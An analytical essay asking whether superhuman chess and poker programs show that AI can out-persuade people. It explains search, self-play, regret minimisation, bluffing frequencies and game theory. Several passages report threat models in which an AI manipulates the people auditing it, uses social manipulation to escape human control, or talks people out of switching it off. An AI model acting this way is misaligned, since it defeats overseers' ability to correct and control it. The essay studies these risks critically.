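# Does superhuman play at chess and poker show that AI can out-persuade people?

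## The argument from games to persuasion

Computer programs play chess and poker better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in a 1997 match, and the gap has grown since. Poker took about twenty years longer. Between 2017 and 2019, programs beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em, first in two-player games and then in six-player games. Poker also rewards making an opponent believe something false. Some people therefore expect, or simply assume, that machines will become better than people at persuasion, which means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them.

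The meaning of "superhuman" shifts in this debate. It is safest to call a system superhuman only if it outperforms the best available people at a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. Deep Blue, for example, was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else.

The question matters for fraud and propaganda because both have always needed a lot of human labour to write to targets, answer their doubts and keep conversations going for weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that persuasive AI would free scammers and disinformation campaigns from that shortage of workers, and that a political campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival with the stronger case. They also worry that an AI whose aims differ from its overseers' could win over the people whose job is to audit it. Tadepalli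 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself could still convince people to act for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, mentions welcome uses too, such as helping people to quit smoking or to drop harmful conspiracy theories.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Not all writers on AI use "deception", "manipulation" and "persuasion" the same way. Deception is intentionally getting someone to believe something false. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence through communication, honest or not. Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

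Suppose a charity's fundraiser phones a widow and she gives £20. He persuaded her, in Simon's sense, if he told her what the money buys and where to read the accounts, then left her to think about it. If he invented a rich donor who would double every gift made before midnight, he deceived her, and manipulated her by doing so. He manipulated her without deception if he told her nothing false but, having learned that her husband died last month, rang late in the evening and kept steering the talk back to her husband until she paid to end the call.

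The charity records £20 in each case, whatever prompted the donation. Most experiments on persuasion have the same limitation, because they measure how much an attitude or a donation changed, and experimenters can't tell from that measurement alone what caused the change. The broad sense of persuasion is therefore the practical one for comparing AI with people.

People still disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reports that Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, said manipulation can be good if someone uses it for good, such as persuading people to eat better. Simon would ask how the persuader went about it before calling that manipulation. Poker is also hard to classify, because a bluff is plainly deception, yet everyone at the table agreed to bluffing by sitting down, and nobody feels wronged by it as the widow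 would.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines play chess and poker far better than the best people.
2. Winning at these games takes planning, predicting what an opponent will do and, in poker, deceiving the opponent.
3. Persuading people takes the same abilities.
4. Persuasion, like chess, leaves a lot of room above the best human performance.

Therefore machines will out-persuade people.

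Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is true of human players, but it doesn't follow that it is true of machines, because a program can do a task without the abilities people need for it. Bostrom (2014) makes this point about chess in *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book on what might follow if machines came to exceed human intelligence. Engineers built a very strong chess player around a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors, and Bostrom writes of the result, "It plays chess; it can do no other." It needed none of the abilities that people once supposed, perhaps reasonably, a grandmaster-level program would need, such as abstract concepts, flexible planning and maybe a model of its opponent's thinking.

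Premise 3 is partly plausible, because a good canvasser does plan a conversation, anticipate objections and prepare for them. But these skills may be only a small part of canvassing, since a canvasser also has to win the listener's trust and keep them in the conversation, which a chess player never has to do with an opponent.

Premise 4 concerns the ceiling, the best result that any player could reach. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where two competent children will draw every game and even an infinitely clever machine could only draw against them. Chess programs eventually played far better than Kasparov, but people could not have known for certain beforehand that this was possible. Where persuasion falls between these two games is the most contested point in the argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who doubt that AI could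 do much better than skilled human persuaders.

The argument also changes what it means by "machines". In premise 1 the word refers to game programs, but in the conclusion it refers to the systems that might talk to voters or scam victims. Those are large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text. A skill that one kind of system has is no use to the other unless somebody finds a way to transfer it.

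### Proof, evidence or reminder

As a proof, the argument would fail even if all four premises were true. In premises 2 and 3, "takes" means "requires", and an ability can be required without being sufficient. Accountancy takes arithmetic, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant, but it can't do an accountant's job. One could add a fifth premise, that the abilities that win games carry over to systems that talk and are together sufficient for persuading people. But that premise contains nearly the whole conclusion, so a person who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise for the same reasons.

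The conclusion of a bad argument can still be true, so these flaws don't show whether AI can out-persuade people. Researchers can test that directly with experiments that compare how persuasive AI and people are.

A more modest reading treats success at games as evidence, something that raises the probability of superhuman persuasion without establishing it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows what the size of the rise depends on. Let H be the hypothesis that machines will out-persuade people, and G the fact that machines win at chess and poker. Then

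odds of H after learning G = odds of H before × P(G if H is true) / P(G if H is false).

Everything turns on the last fraction. Take someone who starts at 50%. If that person thinks game mastery was 90% likely in a world where machines will out-persuade people, and only 30% likely in a world where they will not, the fraction is 3 and the probability rises to 75%. But suppose machines would very probably have mastered these games in either world, with chances of 95% and 90%. Now the fraction is about 1.06, and the probability creeps up from 50% to 51%. (The figures are invented, to show the mechanism.)

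Bostrom's history of chess favours the second calculation. If a special-purpose algorithm on fast hardware was enough, AI would have become superhuman at chess whether or not superhuman persuasion was within reach. Poker may deserve a larger fraction because it involves hidden cards and bluffing, though how much larger depends on how the programs bluff. Adding more games strengthens the argument less than one might hope. Bostrom's table of game-playing programs around 2014 lists superhuman ones for checkers, backgammon, Othello, chess and Scrabble, among others. It rates poker as "varied", with programs superhuman in some variants but slightly below the best people at a full table of Texas hold 'em. Every game in the table has fixed rules and a result that a computer can score, so the successes are closer to one piece of evidence repeated than to a dozen separate ones.

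Tadepalli asks a version of this question that better fits the AI of 2026. AI has made great progress on tasks whose answers a machine can check, and people now want to know whether that progress will extend to "fuzzy" tasks, where quality is hard to judge. Chess is about as checkable as a task can be. He regards persuasion as a rare fuzzy task where one can compare test results with events in the world, which makes it a valuable test case for fuzzy tasks in general.

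At a minimum, superhuman play shows that the best human performance need not be the limit. Anyone who argues that AI cannot out-persuade a great orator because nobody ever has is assuming that human champions mark the limit of what is possible, and chess is a counterexample. This minimal argument is safe, but it leaves open whether persuasion is like chess, where there was room to surpass the best humans, or like noughts and crosses, where people can already play perfectly.

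### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Machines will out-persuade people" can mean two different things. The weak version is that AI beats human experts on average at a set persuasion task, such as a ten-minute text conversation about a policy. An AI would meet this standard if it moved the average listener a few points further than the experts did, even if most listeners still disagreed with it at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues reported a result of this kind in June 2026.

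The strong version of the claim is that AI can get almost anyone to do almost anything. Elon Musk seems to have meant something like this in an October 2026 post, which Tadepalli reproduces. He wrote that many people will "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning won over in one go, and that he might be one of them.

A small edge is more decisive in chess than it usually is in persuasion. A chess player who is slightly better on each move wins most games, because small advantages accumulate and the rules turn the total into a win. No rule turns a three-point shift in a listener's opinion into full agreement. Elections are a partial exception, since a small shift in a close race can decide who governs.

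That exception is one reason not to dismiss the weak conclusion as harmless. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted online, goes further and argues that the minimum dangerous level of persuasive power is not far above that of human cult leaders, who need only some converts. An AI could focus on whoever was easiest to sway, including children. The essay also cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which people act in the interest of a chatbot persona and at odds with their earlier behaviour. Those cases show that existing systems can influence some adults. They are weak evidence of superhuman skill, because human cult leaders produce similar converts and nobody has compared the two while controlling for audience size or effort.

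### Who argues what

Few prominent writers, if any, argue directly from a chess or poker result to persuasion. The closest argument is broader, going from game programs to superintelligence in general. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats chess programs as a preview of what a superintelligent machine would be like. Its author would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, against all the world's grandmasters, even if they could confer for a day over each move. But the author concludes in the heading that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

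Bostrom discusses game programs and persuasion separately. He covers games in his history of narrow AI. When he turns to what a superintelligence could do, he sets chess ratings aside as uninformative. He objects to IQ scores for the same reason, since a machine with a score of 6,455 might have only a bundle of tricks for IQ questions. He instead lists six "superpowers", including "social manipulation". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises its uses as escaping human control, gaining support and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

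Bostrom argues that an AI could gain that power through general intelligence. A machine that is good enough at AI research could improve itself and build whatever social skills it lacks, so its early weakness with people would not predict its later ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the link between intelligence and power in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but has gained no comparable power from it. If Davis is right, a large gain in intelligence might bring only a modest gain in influence over people.

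The chess program Stockfish plays a larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). In the book's published description, superintelligences crush humanity as easily as algorithms crush the best human chess players. The book uses the example more carefully to make a point about prediction. According to Adler's review, it separates "hard calls", about the path that events will take, from "easy calls", about where they end up. Nobody can foresee the motion of each molecule in a melting ice cube, or every move Stockfish will play against a human, but we can predict that the ice will melt and the human will lose.

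The chess example is a fair reply to someone who says "I can't imagine what it could possibly say to change my mind." A chess amateur can't see the winning move either, and that failure proves little. But the example doesn't show that a persuasive argument exists. We can predict that Stockfish will win because we have seen it win a great many games and because the players start level. The result is harder to predict when they don't. In a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a strong amateur reports beating Stockfish at the first attempt when the program started a rook down, then losing badly to LeelaQueenOdds, a program set up to play without its queen. So the outcome depended on the handicap and on what the program was built for. Talking someone out of a settled conviction looks more like a game the program starts with a handicap than a game from the normal starting position.

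Yudkowsky and Soares's case for superhuman persuasion does not depend on chess. They define superintelligence, in a passage that Adler quotes, as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". If persuasion is one of those tasks, then such an AI out-persuades people more or less by definition, and the remaining question is whether anyone will build it.

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast in a post that Tadepalli reproduces that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Bostrom, by contrast, treats social power as something that a generally superior mind can acquire. Altman's forecast treats persuasion as a skill that machines may master early and separately, much as they mastered chess, but he doesn't mention games in the post or give any reason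 for the forecast. By October 2025 he was more worried about persuasion by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the programme notes for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, bases his argument about AI persuasion on what the systems learn from text rather than on games. He told *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that AI systems would be very good at convincing people "because they'll have learned from all the novels that were ever written", along with Machiavelli and every recorded political intrigue. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he linked this to the danger that a system might talk people out of switching it off. In a later interview, reported in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at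 emotional manipulation*, he said that people manipulate one another a great deal and leave written traces of it all over the web, and that a model picks up the technique by learning to predict the next word in those documents.

Hinton's argument avoids the weakest step in the argument from games, because the system that learns the skill is also the one that talks to people. But learning from human examples explains only how a model could become as manipulative as the people who wrote them, not how it could become better. Hinton gives two reasons it could. The first is that a model learns from far more text than any person could read. The second is that it can use information about its target. He cites studies in which AI matched people at manipulation when neither could see the target's Facebook page, and did better when both could. Games against Stockfish can't confirm or refute that claim,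 because it is about experiments on people.

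## How programs beat people at chess and poker

Premise 1 was that machines play chess and poker far better than the best people, and premise 2 was about the abilities needed to win. The builders of the strongest programs have published how their programs choose moves, so we can check what kind of planning, prediction and deception the programs use.

### Searching and scoring in chess

A traditional chess program has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search runs through the moves a player could make, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. Even a fast computer can't follow every line to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth and the evaluation scores each position reached.

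Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish did this in 2016, and they note that Deep Blue had a very similar design. The evaluation was a weighted sum. Human experts drew up a list of features that matter in a position, such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the structure of the pawns. Each feature got a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program added everything up:

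score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The program chooses a move by working backwards from these scores, using a rule called minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The positions after A score +3 and −1 for White, and the positions after B score +1 and 0. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. White should play B, even though A could lead to +3. A real search applies the same rule at every level of a much deeper tree.

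A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip much of the search. If the program has already found that B is worth 0 and then finds the −1 reply to A, it can drop A at once, because any further replies could only make A worse. Classical programs also stored prepared opening moves and tables that gave the perfect move in every position with six pieces or fewer.

The program plans, in the sense that it will turn down a free pawn if taking it loses the queen six moves later. But its prediction of what an opponent will do is crude. Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that the program's own evaluation rates best for them, whether the opponent is Kasparov or a nervous beginner.

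### Learning from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero did without the experts' list of features. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of chess and a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable weights, and set those weights at random. For each position, the network outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The probabilities guide the search towards the moves worth examining.

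The program then played against itself. Before each move it ran 800 simulations, each one following a line of play from the current position, and it spent most of them on moves that the network favoured or that had turned out well so far. It then picked a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations had gone down each one. At the end of the game the rules supplied the true result, z, and a training step adjusted the network's weights to reduce this error:

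error = (z − v)² − π · log p

Here π is the share of the simulations that each move received. (The full formula has a third term, which stops the weights from growing too large.) The first part of the error shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. As the network learns to predict those choices, the next search starts from better guesses and gives the network better choices to learn from.

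AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, and no person had to judge any of them, because the rules of chess determine who won. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at a minute a move, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its better evaluation of positions more than made up for its much smaller search.

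The same method also produced a program that beat the reigning champion program at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Another beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go, though that version of the earlier program had trained for only three days. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be general as well as strong. "General" here describes the learning method, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, and the copy trained on chess was of no use at Go. The method requires a game that a computer can play against itself and score.

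Stockfish has since adopted half of AlphaZero's approach: it evaluates positions with a neural network but still uses a descendant of its old search. Its developers added a small, fast network in 2020 and removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1. On the best hardware, version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a strong network from Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero.

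### How large the gap in chess is

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into a forecast. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With no gap the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, which happens to be what AlphaZero scored when it beat Stockfish without losing a game. A gap of 400 gives 0.91.

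*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post by a chess-playing blogger, puts Stockfish at about 3700 and the human record, set by the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. Taking the gap as a round 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and

E = 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.990

Carlsen at his best could therefore expect to score about one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws rather than a win. The gap is wider now. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen was rated 2804 in December 2026, his lowest since November 2010, though still the highest in the world. Against a program rated 3700, his expected score would be about 0.006 points per game.

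These figures are less precise than their decimal places make them look. An Elo rating only has meaning relative to other players in the same pool, and people and top programs hardly ever play each other on level terms. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results from a group of volunteers who play chess programs against one another. Their lists rate Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess and 4093 in another. Carlsen's rating comes from a different pool, so subtracting it from either number would not reliably measure the gap between him and Stockfish.

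But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. The blogger mentions that in November 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura after giving him a two-pawn head start. In December 2026 Nakamura was tied with one other player for second place in the world, 12 points behind Carlsen. The Stockfish developers say that their program is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. Premise 1 is therefore very secure for chess.

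The blogger's main point is that Stockfish misjudges what chess players call fortresses. In a fortress, one side has a large advantage in pieces but can't break through, because the other side has sealed itself in and can shuffle its king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish scores the position as winning until its search reaches the point where the rules declare a draw, after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A commenter on the post replies that the developers could probably fix this but haven't bothered, since fortresses are rare and the fix would add complexity for little gain in strength. Either way, a program can be hundreds of rating points stronger than Carlsen and still misjudge a kind of position that most club players understand.

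### Why poker needs another method

In no-limit Texas hold 'em, each player gets two private cards, and five more cards go face up on the table for everyone to use. Players bet in four rounds. A player can bet up to their whole stack of chips, and an opponent who won't match the bet has to fold and give up the pot.

The method that works for chess fails in poker because players hold private cards. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, show why with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret, using a chess-style search. The search assumes that the opponent will play well, which in this game means choosing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Against that opponent, every choice earns zero on average, so the search rates all three equally and may pick rock every time. An opponent who notices this can play paper and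 win every game.

In rock-paper-scissors and poker, unlike in chess, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets big only with excellent cards, opponents soon learn to fold to big bets. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes one algorithm for games with and without hidden information, makes the general point that players must avoid revealing their private information through their actions. In practice they have to randomise, and the hard part is getting the probabilities right.

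Poker programs look for an equilibrium strategy, a way of playing in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average against any opponent over many hands, as long as the players take turns going first. This guarantee fails in most other situations, including poker with three or more players. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option with equal probability, and this strategy can't win on average either. But poker is complicated enough that people make mistakes against an equilibrium strategy, and those mistakes cost them money even though the program doesn't try to provoke them.

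### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard algorithm for finding such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation. "Regret" here is a number, the amount that a different action would have gained. "Counterfactual" refers to actions that the program could have taken but didn't. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Play a hand against a copy of the program. In the first round, choose every action at random.
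2. Go back to each decision and work out what every available action would have earned. The regret for an action is that amount minus the average earned by the mixture of actions the program was using.
3. Add the new regrets to the totals from earlier rounds. Next time, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring any action whose total is zero or less.
4. After a very large number of rounds, take the average of the strategies used along the way.

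Suppose the program faces a bet and can fold, call or raise. In this invented example, it does each a third of the time in round 1. Going back over the hand shows that folding earns −1 chip, calling 0.5 and raising 2, so the program earned 0.5 on average. Each action's regret is what it earns minus that average, which gives −1.5 for folding, 0 for calling and +1.5 for raising. Only raising has a positive total regret, so the program always raises in round 2.

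But the opposing copy has been learning too, and raising now loses against it. Folding still earns −1, calling would earn 1 and raising earns −2. Because the program raised every time, its mixture also earned −2, so the new regrets are +1 for folding, +3 for calling and 0 for raising. Adding them to the old regrets gives −0.5 for folding, 3 for calling and 1.5 for raising. In round 3 the program therefore calls two thirds of the time, raises one third of the time and never folds.

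Because the strategy can swing like this from one round to the next, the last step averages it over all the rounds. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states that if neither player's average regret per round is more than a small amount ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. The method works because the algorithm drives average regret towards zero, so in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy gets as close to equilibrium as desired, given enough rounds.

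The second step is possible only because the program controls both sides. It can replay the hand with a raise and compute exactly how the copy would have responded.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built the two programs that beat the professionals. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the first, Libratus, which played the two-player game. That game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to visit, so Libratus practised on a simplified version that treated a $101 bet as a $100 bet and grouped similar hands together. This produced a rough plan for the whole game. In the later betting rounds of a real hand, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation.

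In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. It beat each of them individually and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall. The big blind is a forced bet that starts the betting. Carnegie Mellon University put the winnings at $1.8 million in chips, but the players weren't risking that money. They were competing for shares of a $200,000 prize pool.

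The match had to be long because a few lucky cards can decide an evening of poker. Brown and Sandholm calculated that the probability of winning by so much through luck alone was 2 in 10,000, provided the hands can be treated as independent.

In 2019, Pluribus played the six-player game. In the main experiment, one copy of the program played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $480 per 100 hands. Brown told Science News that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by roughly this margin.

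With so many fewer hands, luck could affect the result more. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method called AIVAT to remove much of the effect of chance, but the result still had a standard error of 25. The probability of doing so well by luck was 0.028, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a 95% range would run from about −1 to 97. A second experiment supports the first. Chris Ferguson, who has won six World Series of Poker events, and Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost by 32 thousandths a hand, with a standard error of 15. Only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own.

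Premise 1 is true of poker, but "far better" describes chess more accurately, because even a superhuman poker player loses often and is better only on average. The standard error over 10,000 hands implies one ten times as large over 100 hands. On those figures, Pluribus would finish a 100-hand session ahead of the professionals only about 58% of the time, even with much of the luck already taken out. Stockfish would score 99% against Carlsen.

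Training Pluribus took only eight days on one server and cost about $144, by Brown and Sandholm's estimate. It played on two ordinary processors, whereas Deep Blue used 480 custom chips. Like AlphaZero, Pluribus learned without data from human games.

### How often to bluff

Bluffing is the part of poker that looks most like persuasion. A much smaller game, devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1950, shows how a program bluffs. It uses only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king.

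Two players each put in one chip (the ante) and get one card. The first player can check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second player can also check, and the higher card takes the pot. If the second player bets one chip instead, the first player must either fold and lose the ante or call by matching the bet, and after a call the higher card wins.

After a check, the second player should always bet a king, because it can't lose. Betting a queen gains nothing, since a jack would fold and a king would call. A jack loses every showdown, so it can win only if the other player folds. Let b be the probability that the second player bluffs by betting a jack.

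Now take the first player's side, holding the queen and facing a bet. The second player has either the king or the jack, and before the bet the two were equally likely. Kings always bet and jacks bet with probability b, so out of every 1 + b bets, 1 comes from a king and b from a jack. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack. On average it earns

(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

while folding always earns −1. If the second player never bluffs, b is 0 and calling earns −2, so the first player should fold every queen. But then the second player is passing up easy bluffs. If the second player always bluffs, b is 1 and calling earns 0, so the first player should call every time, and the bluffs lose money. Neither habit can last. The first player has nothing to gain from calling or from folding only when the two are worth the same:

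(2b − 2) / (1 + b) = −1

2b − 2 = −1 − b

b = 1/3

So the second player should bluff a third of the time when they hold the jack. One bet in four is then a bluff, and a first player who holds the queen loses the same amount on average whether they call or fold.

This calculation uses the payoffs and the number of cards in the pack, not the other player's face, mood or history. Counterfactual regret minimisation reaches the same answer without the algebra. When the program bluffs more than a third of the time, its copy learns to call, the regret for bluffing falls, and the program bluffs less often. When it bluffs less than a third of the time, the copy learns to fold and the program bluffs more often again.

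Pluribus does much the same on a larger scale. When it has to act, it first works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, adjusts the mixture so that its bets reveal little about its cards, and then looks up the action for the hand it actually has. It can mix its play consistently because a computer can keep generating random numbers. Elias thought this was the program's great strength. He said in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that good players all try to mix their play at random, but "most people just can't" do it consistently.

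A defender of premise 2 can fairly answer that a program's bluff is still a bluff, however the program arrived at it. Carnegie Mellon University published a clip of Pluribus winning a pot from professionals with what the university called a "massive bluff". Someone who folds the better hand to such a bluff has usually misjudged the program's cards, and loses money as a result. Poker programs do get people to believe false things, and do so well enough to beat experts.

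The false belief concerns only the hand in play, though. In Kuhn's game, the second player could tell the first before the first deal that he bluffs a third of the time when he holds a jack, and the first player still couldn't do any better with a queen. A fundraiser who falsely claims that a rich donor will double every gift can't tell people in advance how often he lies, because the lie works only on people who trust him.

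### Exploiting an opponent's habits

A poker player can also study an opponent and target that person's weaknesses, which is called exploitation. This is much closer to what a persuader does. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitation means always playing paper against someone who always plays rock. An equilibrium player keeps choosing at random and gains nothing from the opponent's mistake.

Kuhn's game shows both the attraction and the risk of exploiting an opponent's weakness. Suppose the first player always checks at the start, which is consistent with equilibrium play, but never calls with a queen. A second player who holds a jack and checks will lose one chip. Betting instead loses two chips if the first player has the king and wins one if the first player has the queen, for an average loss of half a chip. Bluffing with every jack therefore saves half a chip each time on average. But if the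 first player catches on and starts calling with every queen, each bluff loses two chips, one more than checking would. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate gives up the extra profit but doesn't have to worry about the opponent catching on.

Earlier researchers had often built programs that modelled an opponent to exploit habits such as folding or calling too often. Brown and Sandholm avoided this both times because a program that exploits others can be exploited itself. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and had no information about who its opponents were. The professionals could study Pluribus because every player kept the same alias throughout, but its steady results over the 12 days suggest that they found no weakness to exploit.

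Libratus did make some use of its opponents' behaviour. Each night it took the bet sizes that the four professionals had used most that day in the first betting round, picked those that its simplified game handled worst, and computed better replies to them. Most of this repaired weaknesses in its own strategy and would have helped against any opponent. One form of the method came closer to exploitation. Libratus computed a reply that assumed opponents would use a particular bet size, and used that reply only if they did so most of the time.

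Game programs do risk being exploited. AI systems have beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat them after more practice. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the systems' training methods did not guarantee reaching an equilibrium, so the systems may still have had weaknesses.

Premise 2 is therefore too broad. The programs plan by searching or by practising in advance, and they bluff at calculated frequencies, but they beat the best poker players with hardly any attempt to work out what those particular players were like. Programs were also bad at this at the time. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with a human player's ability to size up an opponent.

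## What changes when people must be won over

Premise 3 was that persuading people takes the same abilities as winning at chess and poker. The programs in the last section learned by playing copies of themselves, and a theorem about two-player zero-sum games explains why that was enough. The theorem does not apply when both players can gain, as a persuader and a listener usually can.

### The minimax theorem

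John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Take a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has a finite number of strategies and may choose among them at random. Let x be the first player's mixture of strategies, y the second player's, and u(x, y) the first player's average winnings. Then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the second player, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything by committing first and revealing their mixture. The value of the game is v, which in Kuhn's three-card poker is −1/18 of a chip for the first player.

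Poker programs rely on the fact that an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least v. A program that finds such a strategy through self-play therefore has this guarantee against people, even if it has never played against one.

It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds. Suppose two training runs find different ones, and the first player from run A meets the second player from run B. A's player averages at least v, and B's player holds any opponent to an average of at most v, so the average result is v, just as it was in training.

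### The driving game

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or keep right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and score 1 each; otherwise they block the road and score 0 each.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Program keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Program keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers meet, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Suppose a program learns this game by self-play, and its copy keeps left with probability p. The program's average score is p if it keeps left and 1 − p if it keeps right. If p is 0.51 early in training, keeping left scores slightly higher, so the program does it more often, which widens the advantage. Eventually it always keeps left and gets the maximum score of 1 against its copy, but it would score 0 on a road where everyone else keeps right.

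More training can't fix this, because the program already has a perfect score. Playing safe doesn't help much either. The most a driver can guarantee, whatever the other driver does, is to pass safely half the time by tossing a coin. A learner who has watched the traffic for a minute will score 1.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, ran a larger version of this game. They trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach their goals on a grid, where each driver saw only the nearby squares. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road, and drivers did worse with partners from a run that used the other side. When the researchers added a few observations of the existing traffic to the training, new drivers learned the correct side. Imitating those observations without self-play was not enough.

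Persuasion has conventions like this too, such as which language to speak, how soon to ask for money and how hard one can push without being rude. The fundraiser and the widow may disagree about how much she should give, which makes their call partly a contest. But it is also partly a driving game, because they need to understand each other and may both want her money to do some good.

### Diplomacy without messages

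The board game Diplomacy has the same mixture. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Since all units are equally strong, an attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes the game as designed so that nobody can win without help. Players normally negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can't send messages and have to show what they want through their moves.

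Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this version by self-play, with no human data. They also trained it for a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but removes any reason to cooperate. In that variant, DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and, after a correction for luck, averaged 78% of the points across all 26.

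In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on records of human games. DORA got 11.0% of the points, less than an even share of 14.3%. But one SearchBot among six DORAs got 1.1%. DORA had learned a way of playing that works well when the other players share it. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also incompatible, and each scored between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other.

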